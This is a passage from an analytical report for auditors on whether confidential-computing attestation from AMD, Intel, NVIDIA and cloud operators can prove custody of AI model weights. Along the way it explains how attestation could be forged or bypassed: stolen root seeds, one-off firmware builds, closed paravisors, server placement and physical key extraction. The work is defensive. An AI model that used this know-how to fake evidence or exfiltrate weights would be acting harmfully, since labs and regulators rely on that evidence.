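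The vendor's sales records would be valuable evidence of whether a certificate was forged. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA know roughly what they made and who bought it. If a lab's host bought 400 processors and the lab's attestation reports come from 401, the difference needs an explanation. The records come from the vendor under suspicion, but a forger inside the company would have to falsify them as well as the certificate, and a different department usually keeps the sales records.

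### Signing firmware and saying which firmware is good

Vendors also sign the firmware that produces the attestation. A dishonest vendor could give one operator a signed build that copies out a virtual machine's memory or puts a false measurement in the report.

How easily an outsider could notice altered firmware depends on whether the report identifies the firmware by its content or only by its version number. AMD's reports give version numbers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), a study of AMD's signing keys, discusses an alternative in which the chip would mix a hash of the firmware into the key, so that altered firmware would produce a different key. One drawback, according to the paper, is that AMD could no longer issue several firmware releases under one version number. This implies that AMD can do so now, and that a special build with the current version number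 would sign with the same key as the ordinary one, so an auditor who saw only the reports couldn't tell them apart.

Intel's TDX quote includes a hash of the TDX module, the main piece of Intel software that isolates the virtual machines. NVIDIA's GPU reports contain firmware measurements that a verifier compares with values published by NVIDIA. These hashes make it harder for a vendor to use a special build undetected, because the build would either change the hash or need a lower layer, also made by the vendor, to misreport it.

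A vendor could also add the hash of a bad build to its list of approved reference values. If the list is public, researchers can ask for the corresponding firmware and examine it. A value that the vendor sent to only one verifier would be harder to find, so an auditor should save the values used in each check and compare them with copies that others hold.

The vendor also decides when a version is too old to trust. Intel publishes a signed file that lists its versions as up to date, out of date or revoked. AMD issues bulletins with minimum versions, and users set their own thresholds. A vendor could misuse this power in mild ways, such as keeping a flawed version on the approved list because a large customer needs another month to update. An outsider can catch this only after the flaw becomes public, by comparing the dates.

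### How a repaired chip proves that it is repaired

AMD's older design shows why version numbers matter. Before SEV-SNP, each chip signed its reports with one fixed key, and the firmware version was just a field in the report. According to Shen and Qin, an attacker could reinstall old, flawed firmware, use the flaw to steal the key, and then sign reports listing any version. New firmware couldn't fix this, because the chip kept the same key.

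The version-dependent key in SEV-SNP is meant to prevent this. Each chip has a secret root seed, which the first boot code, permanently fixed in the silicon, is supposed to keep to itself. The boot code puts the seed through a one-way hash function repeatedly and passes only the result to the firmware. The number of repetitions falls as the version rises. With R for the root seed and H for the hash function, firmware at version v gets a value based on:

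T(v) = H applied 255 − v times to R

Firmware at version 23 gets the seed hashed 232 times, and firmware at version 24 gets it hashed 231 times. Version 24 can compute version 23's value by hashing once more, but the reverse is not feasible because it would require running the hash backwards.

On Milan, AMD's first processor generation with SEV-SNP, the chip does this three times, first with the version of the bootloader, then with that of the SEV firmware, and finally with that of the microcode, the code that controls how the processor carries out instructions. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so the final signing key depends on all three version numbers. If the signature on a report matches the certificate for bootloader 4, firmware 24 and microcode 219, the signer had a key that earlier versions could not have computed.

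When AMD fixes a flaw, it raises the relevant number, but the new number can appear in a report only after the operator installs the update. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the operator can also issue a command that stops the machine from returning to firmware older than the committed version.

The signature can prove that a chip has version 24, provided that the root seed is still secret. But the relying party has only AMD's word that version 24 closes the hole and that AMD signed no bad firmware under the same number.

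### The microcode flaw of 2024 and 2025

Google's security team found that someone with administrator rights on an AMD server could load malicious microcode (CVE-2024-56161). AMD rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10 and said it could lead to loss of confidentiality and integrity for a virtual machine running under SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP is meant to keep out the host's administrator, so until the flaw was fixed, an operator who knew of it could have read a model's weights on a machine with genuine attestations.

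The security specialist known as Solar Designer (2025) copied Google's advisory to a public mailing list in *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*. Together with AMD's bulletin, the thread gives most of the timeline:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| Mid-December 2024 | AMD gives its customers the repair under embargo |
| 21 January 2025 | A Google researcher notices what looks like the repair on a motherboard maker's public site |
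| 3 February 2025 | Google and AMD disclose the flaw |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds its Zen 5 processors to the list of affected products |

For 131 days after Google's report, an outside auditor had no way of knowing that attestations from these machines were less trustworthy than they appeared. There were good reasons for the secrecy. Publishing early would have revealed the flaw to attackers before anyone could fix it, and Google made an exception to its usual disclosure policy to allow for AMD's long supply chain. But AMD's large customers knew about the flaw roughly seven weeks before the auditor could.

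Customers could check the repair themselves. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the minimum values to look for in the attestation report: bootloader 4, SEV firmware 24 and microcode 219. These match AMD's bulletin for Milan. AMD's minimum firmware version for the next generation, Genoa, is 23, so a verifier that applied one threshold to both would either reject repaired Genoa machines or accept flawed Milan ones.

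A lab's statement that it has "installed the patch" is weaker evidence than these numbers. The Linux distribution Ubuntu tells users that its own package for this flaw keeps attestation working but does not fix the underlying problem, and that a full repair needs a BIOS update from the machine's manufacturer. AMD likewise says the operator must update the BIOS and reboot before the machine can attest to the repair.

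In the same case, the vendor was both the source of the flaw and the judge of its repair. AMD wrote the faulty check and its replacement, and decided which version numbers would count as repaired and which products to list as affected. Tavis Ormandy, one of the five Google researchers whom AMD credits with the discovery, wrote in January 2025 that he had only then seen the patch, through the apparent leak, and that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with". Asked whether an attacker could get around the repair by going back to an older version, he replied that he wasn't sure yet. AMD's list of affected products was incomplete for about two months after the disclosure, so an auditor who relied on it in February would have judged a Zen 5 server safe.

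The companies that distribute AMD's code don't fill the gap. Red Hat, another Linux distributor, says in its *CVE-2024-56161* that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over the binary files it receives from hardware vendors; it mostly passes them on.

Google had the skill to build the attack, so it could test for itself whether the repair stopped it. An outsider without that skill can confirm that a machine has the repaired version but has to trust that the repair works.

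Google Cloud has found no evidence that anyone used the flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring because such an attack might leave little trace. The repair also comes too late for any weights already stolen, which remain useful to the thief for as long as the model is worth running. An auditor should therefore ask which firmware versions the lab's machines have run on each date since the weights first reached them, not only the current versions.

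### Flaws that the version number does not reveal

An attacker who extracts the root seed can compute the signing key for every version, past or future, and forge a report that appears to come from a fully repaired machine, so version numbers no longer prove anything. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from Milan processors in 2026, using only software. Their attacker controls the host and can rewrite the firmware stored on its motherboard, as a cloud operator can.

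The attack began with a flaw that AMD acknowledged in a 2021 security bulletin without giving technical details. Nobody had publicly shown that it was exploitable. For over four years, an auditor reading the bulletin would have seen a short entry about an old problem. Shen and Qin reported the first half of the attack to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. They reported the second half on 8 April.

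Several of the proposed repairs would need changes to the silicon or to the boot code inside it, which AMD cannot alter after manufacture. The attack was demonstrated on Milan and may not work on later generations. But an attestation from a Milan machine is now weak evidence of custody unless whoever controls the host can be trusted. Auditors can easily identify these machines because AMD's certificates include the product name. Each generation has its own root, so a seed stolen from a Milan chip cannot produce a report under the Genoa root.

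AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, a bulletin published in August 2026, describes a separate problem that allows unauthorised code to run on the secure processor. AMD said the attack required physical access and was outside its threat model, but issued fixes anyway. The fixes for its EPYC server processors date from November and December 2025, eight or nine months before the bulletin.

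The Milan package did not change the bootloader's version number. According to the bulletin, a single bit in the report's platform information shows the repair instead, and a verifier that only compares version numbers would miss it. The bit is also weaker proof than a higher version number. If no other version number rose in the same package, repaired and unrepaired Milan machines would sign with the same key, and someone who had taken over the secure processor could presumably set the bit to show a repair that had not been made.

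The bulletin also shows how much depends on what the vendor counts as a flaw. AMD excludes physical attacks, which is reasonable for customers who trust their cloud provider's physical security but not its software. But if the building's operator might be helping the lab, physical attacks are one of the auditor's main concerns, and a vendor's statement that no in-scope flaws remain would not cover them.

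### Verification services that the vendor runs

Checking attestations takes some work, so chip vendors offer to do it. A machine or its owner sends evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or to Intel Trust Authority, and the service returns a signed result. Intel promotes its service as independent of the cloud provider that hosts the workload.

A cloud operator that ran the verifier could approve its own machines. If Intel runs the verifier and signs the result, the operator cannot alter it, as long as the relying party checks the signature and the result contains a fresh random number. This is enough for a customer who suspects only the host.

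A verification service run by the chip vendor doesn't help anyone who suspects the vendor itself. When Intel's service checks an Intel quote, one company has designed the chip, certified its key, published the acceptable versions and declared that the machine passes. Using the service doesn't add another company that must be honest, but it does give Intel another way to fail. Someone who took over the service, or an employee with the right access, could return a pass for a machine that had failed, without using the root keys or creating a false certificate.

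The vendor running the service also learns who is asking. A vendor that publishes certificates and reference values for everyone must either deceive everyone or make an extra effort to target one party. A vendor that answers each request individually could return a false pass to one regulator on one day. This is the easiest targeted deception on the list to carry out, but it is also one of the easiest to guard against, because the raw evidence would contradict the result. NVIDIA supplies software for checking its GPUs locally, but that software normally fetches reference values and revocation information from NVIDIA, so the auditor should keep copies of those along with the raw evidence.

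If another vendor's service appraises a chip, the result is a little more independent of the chip vendor, but it still relies on the chip vendor's certificates and reference values.

### The case for trusting vendors, and one false certificate

The main argument for trusting AMD, Intel and NVIDIA is how much they would lose by planting a general backdoor. Their processors run in the data centres of the world's largest companies, some of which rely on them to protect their own users. heise online reports that Google uses AMD's protection to synchronise passkeys, the credentials that replace passwords, between its users' devices. A general backdoor would expose the vendor's best customers, several of which employ people full-time to look for such flaws. If one of them found it, the vendor would lose business worth far more than any favour it had done by planting it.

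Misuse of a vendor's keys would also be hard to keep secret. AMD describes its key service as a system of hardware security modules, devices that use keys without letting staff copy them. If the company manages the modules well, several people would have to cooperate to misuse a key, and any of them might talk. I know of no reason to think the vendors' ordinary employees would willingly take part, and nobody has shown publicly that AMD, Intel or NVIDIA ever issued a false attestation certificate.

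This reasoning is strong against a backdoor in every chip but weaker against a single false certificate, which is less likely to be discovered. Suppose, with invented figures, that exposure would cost a vendor $50 billion. If a general backdoor had a 20% chance of being discovered, the expected cost would be $10 billion, more than almost any favour could be worth. If one false certificate, shown to one auditor, had a 0.1% chance of being discovered, the expected cost would be $50 million, and the vendor might gain more than that by pleasing a lab that buys billions of dollars' worth of processors. An auditor therefore gains more from raising the chance of detection than from considering the size of the vendor's losses. Saved certificates, inventories and requests from several places all raise that chance.

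The losses a vendor would suffer also don't deter people who wouldn't share them. A thief with a stolen signing key has no reputation to protect, and an employee offered a bribe weighs it against the risk to one career. A vendor could also pass off deliberate sabotage as a mistake and expect only the losses that follow a bug. Customers kept using AMD's processors after the microcode flaw, which was reasonable if the flaw was an honest mistake, and nothing suggests otherwise.

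Outside reviews are a better safeguard against bad firmware than against bad certificates. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022), a review of AMD's firmware done for Google, reports flaws including a way for a deactivated virtual machine to reveal its launch secrets and a memory error that leaked private data. Google published a similar review of Intel's TDX in 2023. Both reviews found flaws that the vendors could then fix. Agreeing to such a review is also some evidence of a vendor's honesty, since a dishonest vendor would prefer not to let a demanding customer inspect its code.

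However, a review covers particular code at a particular time. The 2022 review concentrated on the secure processor, and the microcode flaw that became known more than two years later was in a different part of the chip. Firmware reviewers also don't see the certificates that the vendor issues afterwards, so a vendor could pass every review and still sign a false certificate.

Published source code also gives only partial evidence about a vendor. AMD released part of its secure processor's firmware in 2023, and Shen and Qin report that another researcher then found several flaws in it, including typographical errors and missing input checks. Publication helped expose those flaws, but AMD has published no documentation of how it protects the root seed, the part that failed on Milan. Source code is useful evidence about a running machine only if someone can rebuild it and get the same binary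 that the vendor signed. Even then, it doesn't show how the vendor uses its certificate keys.

The vendors' reputations and these reviews are therefore good evidence that AMD's, Intel's and NVIDIA's products do roughly what the companies claim, but much weaker evidence that no one at a vendor has made an exception for one customer.

### Questions to put to a vendor

A vendor that wants outsiders to rely on its attestations should be able to answer these questions in writing. Each question includes a way to check the answer, where one exists.

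- **Who can issue a certificate for a chip?** The vendor should say how many people must act together, whether it logs every certificate, and whether an independent auditor has inspected the log.
- **Can you sign as one of your customers' chips?** This covers stored copies of a chip's secret and the ability to recompute it. "No software can read the key" does not answer the question.
- **Did you make these chips, and whom did you sell them to?** The auditor supplies the identifiers from the lab's reports, and the vendor checks them against its manufacturing and sales records.
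- **Have you ever signed two different firmware builds with the same version number, or a build for one customer?** If so, the auditor should ask for hashes of all of them and an explanation of how a report would distinguish them.
- **What happened with each serious flaw of the last five years?** The auditor needs the dates when the vendor learned of the flaw, gave customers the repair and told the public, and the exact field in the report that proves the repair. Researchers' own timelines are a check on these dates.
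- **Which repairs did not raise a version number?** A verifier that compares only versions will miss them.
- **Which attacks do you exclude from your threat model?** For each one, the vendor should say whether it issues repairs anyway.
- **Which of your processor generations would you advise against using here?** AMD should have something to say about Milan.
- **Who has reviewed your firmware, and what did they leave out?** The auditor should read the full report, and find out whether anyone can rebuild the published code into the signed binary.
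- **Can we check the evidence without your service?** The vendor should supply the certificates, reference values and revocation lists that an auditor needs to repeat the verification offline, months later.

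## Judging the cloud operator

Cloud operators sell confidential machines as protection against the operators themselves. *GA* (Rakeshginjupalli, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, lists "Protection against cloud operators, administrators, and insider threats" among the features of new AMD machines on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. But the operator writes some of the software that runs inside the protected machine, and its staff can open the servers. Either gives it a way around the protection, so an auditor must judge the operator as well as the chip vendors.

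### The operator's code inside the protected machine

Memory encryption keeps out the hypervisor and the host's administrators, but it doesn't protect against code already inside the virtual machine. The cloud operator normally supplies the virtual firmware, which runs first and loads the operating system. Azure also adds a paravisor, which runs inside the virtual machine beneath the customer's operating system and handles its interactions with the hardware. Without breaking the encryption, malicious firmware could load an altered operating system that copies out the weights, and a malicious paravisor could read them directly because it has more privileges than the customer's software.

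The chip measures the firmware, so any change to the firmware changes the hash in the attestation report. If the operator publishes the source code, an outsider can read it, compile it and see whether the hash matches. If the code is secret, the outsider must rely on a reference hash from the operator, so a match shows only that the operator is running the firmware it meant to run.

Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, built a scale around this difference and applied it to three clouds in March 2024. Each level includes those below it:

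- **Level 0:** the customer can verify nothing.
- **Level 1:** the hardware is genuine and up to date.
- **Level 2:** the firmware is the expected one.
- **Level 3:** so are the operating system's kernel, the initial disk image and the start-up options.
- **Level 4:** so are the remaining system files and the applications.

Each cloud received two scores. The "nominal" level is the one a customer can reach by accepting the operator's word where necessary, and the "trustworthy" level is the one a customer can reach without it. Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all had a nominal level of 4, but their trustworthy levels were 0 for Azure, 1 for Google and 2 for AWS. These scores are out of date, but an auditor can still ask any operator for both levels.

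Stopping at level 2 leaves the weights exposed to an altered operating system. Suppose a key broker checks only the hardware and firmware. An altered operating system could create its own pair of keys and request a report from the chip that includes a hash of the public key. The chip would sign the report, since software in the virtual machine can put any data in that field. The report would show a genuine chip with the right firmware, so the broker would send the key to the weights, encrypted with the altered system's public key. Whoever controlled that system could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that the customer in such a case is basically no better off than with no attestation at all.

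Their attacker is someone who has placed a malicious system between the customer and the machine. In a custody claim, the attacker could be the lab, which chooses the operating system. If the attestation report covers nothing above the firmware, the lab could replace its approved serving software with a version that exports the weights, and the measurement would stay the same.

### Five offerings and what a customer could check

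In March 2025, Eisoldt and colleagues compared confidential virtual machines on the three largest clouds by market share, AWS (31%), Azure (20%) and Google (12%). They asked whether a customer could tie a unique identity to a virtual machine, and so know that a report came from that machine and no other. They also examined what the evidence recorded about the software, who recorded it, and whether a verifier could add a fresh random number. Finally, they listed the components that a customer had to trust without checking, and the companies behind them. They later published the study as *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues, 2026) in the proceedings of an IEEE conference on computer security.

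The usual threat model, with sound hardware and an untrusted operator, ruled out some products at once. The researchers left out Amazon's Nitro Enclaves because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the operator. They also left out Google's Confidential Space, which at the time relied on an older AMD technology and on a virtual TPM that Google managed. Azure's Intel machines were still in preview. Five offerings remained, and this is what the study found about them:

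| Offering | How the customer gets the chip's report | Can an outsider rebuild the measured software? | What records the software that loads later? | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines on AMD | Reads a copy saved at start-up | No | Azure's closed virtual TPM, inside the virtual machine | AMD, Azure |
| Azure containers on AMD | Asks the chip | No | The report includes a policy, which closed Azure software enforces | AMD, Azure |
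| AWS virtual machines on AMD | Asks the chip | Yes | Nothing, unless the customer accepts a virtual TPM that AWS runs outside the virtual machine | AMD, AWS |
| Google virtual machines on AMD | Asks the chip | No | Nothing, unless the customer accepts Google's virtual TPM | AMD, Google |
| Google virtual machines on Intel TDX | Asks the chip | No | Intel's registers, which Google's closed firmware fills in | Intel, Google |

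Azure's virtual machines had the weakest evidence. The customer's system could not request a report from the AMD chip. Azure's paravisor requested one during startup and saved it in the virtual TPM, where the customer could read it. A verifier couldn't get its random number into that report, so it couldn't tell a current report from an old one. The virtual TPM could sign fresh statements, and the chip's report contained a hash that authenticated the virtual TPM's key. But the virtual TPM was closed Azure software, and its certificate came from an Azure authority that Eisoldt and colleagues found poorly documented.

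Red Hat describes two chains of trust in Azure's arrangement. The first starts from AMD's root key and ends when Azure's attestation service releases the secrets needed to build the virtual TPM. This process appears to depend on proprietary Microsoft software. The second chain has the virtual TPM as its root. An auditor who gets only the virtual TPM's signatures has evidence only from the second chain, whose root is Microsoft's software.

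Azure's container service came closer to supporting a custody claim. Its report contained the hash of a policy that named the container images allowed to run and the commands they could execute, which nearly defines the approved code. However, the program that enforces the policy is part of a closed system image. A customer could prove which policy was set but had to trust Azure to enforce it.

On AWS, anyone could compile the firmware and reproduce its measurement, but the chip measured nothing else. AWS also ran each customer's system image through a closed tool before launch and did not let the customer export the result, so even if the chip had measured the operating system, customers would have had nothing to compare the measurement with. Customers could tighten the rules about which software may start, but when the researchers did so, the measurement in the attestation report didn't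 change.

Of the five, only Google's Intel machines had measurements that let a customer uniquely identify them, because Intel's extra registers covered the boot loader, the kernel and the application. Those measurements were only as reliable as the firmware that recorded them, and Google kept that firmware closed-source.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude, with good support, that every operator remained a trusted party, but they go too far in adding that, strictly speaking, this makes the products superfluous. A thief who has broken into the host but doesn't work for the operator still faces encrypted memory, and Scopelliti and colleagues recommend the same products as an extra layer of defence for customers who are willing to trust their cloud. An auditor should conclude only that the chip vendor and the operator jointly supplied the evidence in all five cases, and that an honest chip vendor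 could not make up for a dishonest operator.

The study traces the closed layers partly to legal obligations and partly to firmware that customers can't supply themselves, so they aren't necessarily a sign of bad faith. In some uses, such as hospitals or banks pooling data, the participants worry about one another and treat the cloud as neutral. The study examined ordinary confidential machines, but a large model needs GPU servers, so an auditor has to repeat the study's questions for the exact type of machine that holds the weights.

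### What the operators have changed

All three clouds have since filled some of these gaps. In February 2026, *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs* (simranparkhe, 2026) reported on a Microsoft blog that Azure's Intel machines had left preview with an open-source paravisor called OpenHCL. Outsiders can now read the code for this layer, which had to be taken on trust in the 2025 study. The post doesn't mention a way to rebuild OpenHCL and compare the result with the measurement in an attestation report. Without one, nobody outside Microsoft can confirm that the published code is what is running. The post also calls these machines Azure's first confidential offering to use OpenHCL, which implies that the AMD machines announced five months earlier launched with the closed layer. An auditor should therefore ask which series of Azure machine the lab rents, because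 the open-source paravisor appears to run on only some of them.

*Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, FOSDEM, 1 February 2026) reports the results of running attestation tools on AWS, Azure, Google and Sakura, a Japanese provider. On Azure's Intel machines, all four registers that can record what loads after launch contained only zeroes, and Azure did not supply the event log that would explain them. On Google's Intel machines, the first three registers held real values, and only the fourth, which Suzaki lists as reserved, was all zeroes. Azure's machines were presumably still in preview when Suzaki tested them, so Microsoft may have changed this since. A lab that offers a quote from Azure should be able to show whether those registers are still empty. If they are, Intel's signature covers only the launch state, and the record of what loads afterwards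 depends on the virtual TPM.

AWS (2025) dealt with its unmeasured operating system in September 2025 by announcing instance attestation for its virtual machines, including those with GPUs and AI chips. The customer builds a special system image, and AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that the image's hash covers its entire contents, including the applications and the boot process, which is far more than an AMD report covers on the same cloud. But the signature comes from NitroTPM, AWS's virtual TPM. Eisoldt and colleagues had refused to count NitroTPM because it runs outside the protected machine, under the control of AWS's hypervisor.

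The registers in the new evidence also don't show outsiders when AWS has changed its own firmware. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* states that the registers for early boot code always contain constant values, so that AWS can update that code safely. This spares customers a failed check after each update. A lab on AWS may thus be able to offer both an AMD report, which comes from an independent company but covers little of the software, and a NitroTPM document, which covers the software well but is reliable only if AWS is honest.

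AWS has also tried to show that its hypervisor deserves this trust. Its conference slides (AWS, 2026) list a 2023 outside review of the Nitro system's security claims and a 2026 isolation engine with formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification. Such a proof is good evidence that one virtual machine can't read another's memory, but a regulator can't use it to check which code AWS loaded on a particular server or whether somebody at AWS signed a false statement.

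Google still manages its own firmware, but it now gives customers a way to recognise it. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* warns that Intel's evidence verifies the hardware but not the firmware, and shows how to compare the firmware's measurement with reference values that Google signs and keeps in a public store. Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware* describes the same signed endorsements for AMD machines. This would make it more awkward for Google to run a special build for one customer, because it would have to publish the build's hash, sign an endorsement that it showed to only one auditor, or leave the build unendorsed. An auditor who keeps a copy of the public store can look for all three. Auditors must still take Google's word for what the endorsed firmware does.

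For software above the firmware, such as the operating system, a lab using Google's Intel machines can offer evidence signed by Intel, but on Google's AMD machines Google signs the corresponding evidence. According to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, customers who want measurements of the boot loader, kernel and applications on AMD machines can use a virtual TPM, which Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes as software that Google manages.

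The large clouds rely on their own virtual TPMs partly by choice. Suzaki found that Sakura's customers run at a lower AMD privilege level, with a virtual TPM that loses its keys at each reboot and so keeps no lasting secrets on the operator's disks. The chip's own attestation can cover such a virtual TPM, but Suzaki suspects it may not cover the ones AWS, Azure and Google use.

### Firmware from somebody else

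A customer could avoid closed firmware by supplying its own. According to *Move fast, make shit*, a 2025 blog post by a Google engineer who works on confidential computing, Azure once offered this option privately, but too few customers wanted to maintain firmware themselves. Such firmware is hard to write because it has to work with a hypervisor whose workings the customer can't see. The engineer guesses that a proper system for distributing it would cost at least $20 million to build and $1 million a year to maintain, and doubts that there is enough demand to pay for the system.

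Those sums are small beside what a frontier lab spends on servers, so a lab or a group of regulators could afford to ask for replacement firmware. But for a custody claim it matters who writes it. If the lab does, the auditor has to trust the party under examination instead of an operator who might be dishonest. The engineer suggests that a company such as Red Hat, which already maintains open firmware, could sell the replacement as a service, and that would suit a regulator better than firmware from the lab or its host.

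Published code has its own drawbacks. The engineer points out that AWS's open firmware derives from a 2022 release and is not well maintained. Google builds its firmware with internal tools, so an outsider using a different compiler would get a different hash from the same source. An operator that wants others to reproduce its measurements has to publish its build tools as well as its code. Operators also replace firmware when they update their hypervisors, and a restart can move a virtual machine to a new version, so an earlier review may not cover the firmware it now runs.

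### What a verification service has checked

A lab may show the signed result of an attestation service instead of raw evidence. The cloud operator often runs that service. Azure's service runs inside an Intel SGX enclave and can attest to itself, but Eisoldt and colleagues found that its code was closed, so customers could compare its measurement only with a value from Azure.

A signed pass may also cover less than it appears to. When *Move fast, make shit* appeared, Microsoft's service checked that a quote was genuine and then passed on the measurements, leaving the customer to compare them with known-good values. Intel's service checked the quote and the security status of Intel's own module but not the other measurements. Google's checked more, including the kernel and the identity of a container, but only for its Confidential Space product, and it trusted a virtual TPM supplied by the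 host. The services may have improved since. The engineer said they differed because each company was trying to satisfy some of its customers, whose requirements were vague.

On Azure, the customer can write the policy that the attestation service applies, and in a custody claim the customer is the lab. A lab could write a policy that accepts almost any software, then show a regulator a passing result with an authentic Microsoft signature. The auditor therefore needs the text of the policy as well as the result.

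Microsoft also lets customers of its Intel machines use Intel's service, which Intel offers to companies that want "operator independent attestation". Intel, rather than Microsoft, then judges the virtual machine, but that machine still contains Microsoft's software. Scopelliti and colleagues note that third-party services cannot raise a cloud's trustworthy level, because they depend on the evidence the operator makes available.

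### The building and the choice of machine

Even with better software, the operator would have to be trusted, because the operator also controls the hardware. In 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology used physical access and cheap equipment to obtain the keys that sign attestations on current Intel and AMD servers, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine pass every attestation check. The researchers found that the problem extends to NVIDIA's GPUs, since a confidential GPU server relies on the processor's attestation.

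Intel and AMD responded with advisories saying that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, as they had said after two similar findings shortly before. The vendors' guarantee therefore holds only if nobody with bad intentions has had physical access to the machine, and the attestation can't show whether anyone has. The auditor has to assume that the operator has prevented such access, or find evidence of it elsewhere.

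An operator that wanted to cheat would need to tamper with only a few machines, because it also decides where each workload runs. The engineer in *Move fast, make shit* explains that if one machine's secrets have been extracted, the operator can send the target's work to that machine.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an operator gains by controlling placement. Suppose that an operator has 10,000 suitable servers, one of which it has compromised, and that a lab's model starts on 20 of them each day. If the operator placed the model at random, the chance of using the compromised server on a given day would be 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. Over a year the chance would be 1 − 0.998³⁶⁵, or about 52%. If the operator chooses the servers, it can put the model on the compromised one on the first day. Doing so once could be enough if that server holds the whole model, since the thief needs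 to copy the weights only once.

An outsider can notice this only by knowing which machines ran the model. On AMD machines, the attestation report reliably identifies the processor only if the chip's own key signed it. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP* states that machines on shared hardware use the operator's key. Its other example ends with a signature from the chip's own key, which suggests that a lab renting whole servers can get reports that identify them. An auditor could then agree on a fixed list of processors with the lab, have someone inspect and seal those servers, and check that the key broker refuses every other chip. The operator would then have to tamper with a server on the list, and a broken seal might reveal the tampering.

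Someone who has stolen a listed chip's key can sign as that chip from anywhere, so a listed identifier in a report doesn't prove that the work took place in a sealed rack. *Proof of Cloud* proposes cryptographic proof that a machine is in a particular data centre, which would reduce this problem but wouldn't show how the staff there behave. Inspections are even weaker evidence when the lab is its own host, because the people who break the seals and those who keep the records then work for the company being inspected.

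### The case for trusting a host anyway

Some people who build these systems don't consider the operator's remaining power a failure. In *Move fast, make shit*, the Google engineer argues that many people misread the technology's promise by treating hosts as enemies who would exploit any hole at once. In the engineer's view, customers have to trust their host anyway, because no system is unbreakable, especially for someone with physical access, and a host has no business reason to attack its own customers. In this view, confidential computing makes misconduct harder to commit and easier to discover, but it was never meant for a host that the customer presumes to be hostile.

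The comparison with an ordinary cloud server supports the engineer's view. On an ordinary server, an administrator with the right permissions can copy a virtual machine's memory, and the only trace may be an entry in the operator's own logs. To do the same on a confidential machine, the operator would need a special firmware build or a tampered server, either of which takes more people and leaves evidence that others might find. The engineer recommends that operators sign all their firmware, so that a one-off build stands out, and publish each version a couple of weeks before using it, so that researchers have time to compare it with the last.

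How much protection this adds depends on the attacker. An administrator who works remotely without accomplices faces a serious obstacle, but a technician who can spend time alone with a server faces a much smaller one after the findings of 2025. If the whole company is the attacker, the main obstacle is the risk of discovery, which depends on whether anyone is looking.

Customers usually check for misconduct by the cloud operator because they would be the victims. A lab that is colluding with its host won't check, and the host also has weaker business reasons to behave well. Misconduct is then easier to discover only if the regulator holds its own evidence, such as raw attestation reports, saved firmware hashes and records from the data center.

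### What to ask, and what counts as "trust us"

The auditor should put these requests to the lab, which can pass them to its host. If an answer falls in the right-hand column, the auditor should not reduce their doubt about the operator in the calculation. Such an answer isn't proof of dishonesty, since some operators have nothing better to offer yet.

| Ask for | An answer an outsider can check | An answer that amounts to "trust us" |
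|---|---|---|
| The machine type, region and chip for every place where the weights are decrypted | A list that agrees with the certificates in the raw reports | "We use confidential computing" |
| The software that the operator puts inside the virtual machine | Source code, build tools and a hash that the auditor can reproduce | A hash from the operator, with no code behind it |
| The record of what loaded after the firmware | Registers under the chip vendor's signature that cover the serving software, with the event log | Empty registers, or values signed only by the operator's virtual TPM |
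| A report that includes the auditor's own random number | A new report with the chip's signature and that number in it | A copy saved at start-up, or a new signature from the operator's software alone |
| The verification result | The raw evidence and the full policy, so that the auditor can repeat the check | A signed pass without the policy |
| The processors that have run the model | Chip identifiers for every server, and a key broker that refuses all others | "Our scheduler places the work automatically" |
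| Every firmware version used since the weights arrived | Dated hashes that match a public archive | "Customers always get the latest version" |
| Any firmware, hardware change or access rule made for this lab alone | A signed list of exceptions, with the hashes and the people who approved them | "We treat all customers the same" |
| Who has had physical access to the servers | Entry records, camera footage, numbered seals and visits by an inspector whom the auditor chooses | A general security certificate for the data centre |

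## Judging what governments could compel

An honest company can produce false evidence if a government forces it to. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are American, as are the three largest cloud providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. On the most common attested servers, a single government therefore has legal power over every company that signs the evidence. How much this matters to an auditor depends on whether the government wants to copy the weights, give somebody else a false assurance, or put a hidden control in the chip.

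A government that wants a copy of the weights would normally go to the lab, which had them in readable form during training and usually controls the key broker. The lab can hand over a copy without accessing a protected machine, and every attestation it later shows an auditor would still be genuine. To get a copy without the lab's knowledge, the government would have to compel the cloud operator. The operator normally holds only encrypted files, so it would need the key, altered firmware or physical access to the server. An order to either company could stay secret for years, because few people need to know about it and copying leaves the original file in place.

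To produce a false assurance, a government would need help from someone whose signature outsiders accept, which could be the chip vendor, the company that runs the verifier, or an operator whose own virtual TPM signs the evidence. A state might want a false assurance if it had promised other countries that a model would run only with certain safeguards and then wanted to run it without them. The order would involve a handful of people, and an outsider without saved certificates or an inventory would probably never notice.

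Only the vendor or the factory that makes its chips could add a hidden control, such as a way to locate, disable or read a chip remotely. The control would be easier to hide in firmware for a few selected machines than in every chip. A government can also require a control openly by statute, and the US Congress is close to doing this for location checks.

### American law and the FBI's request to Apple

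The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires companies that provide communications or remote computing services to hand over customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. A warrant served on an American cloud operator therefore covers a customer's weights in its Frankfurt data centre, and a court can forbid the operator to tell the customer. AMD's root key is outside the Act, because it is neither a customer's communication nor a record about a customer.

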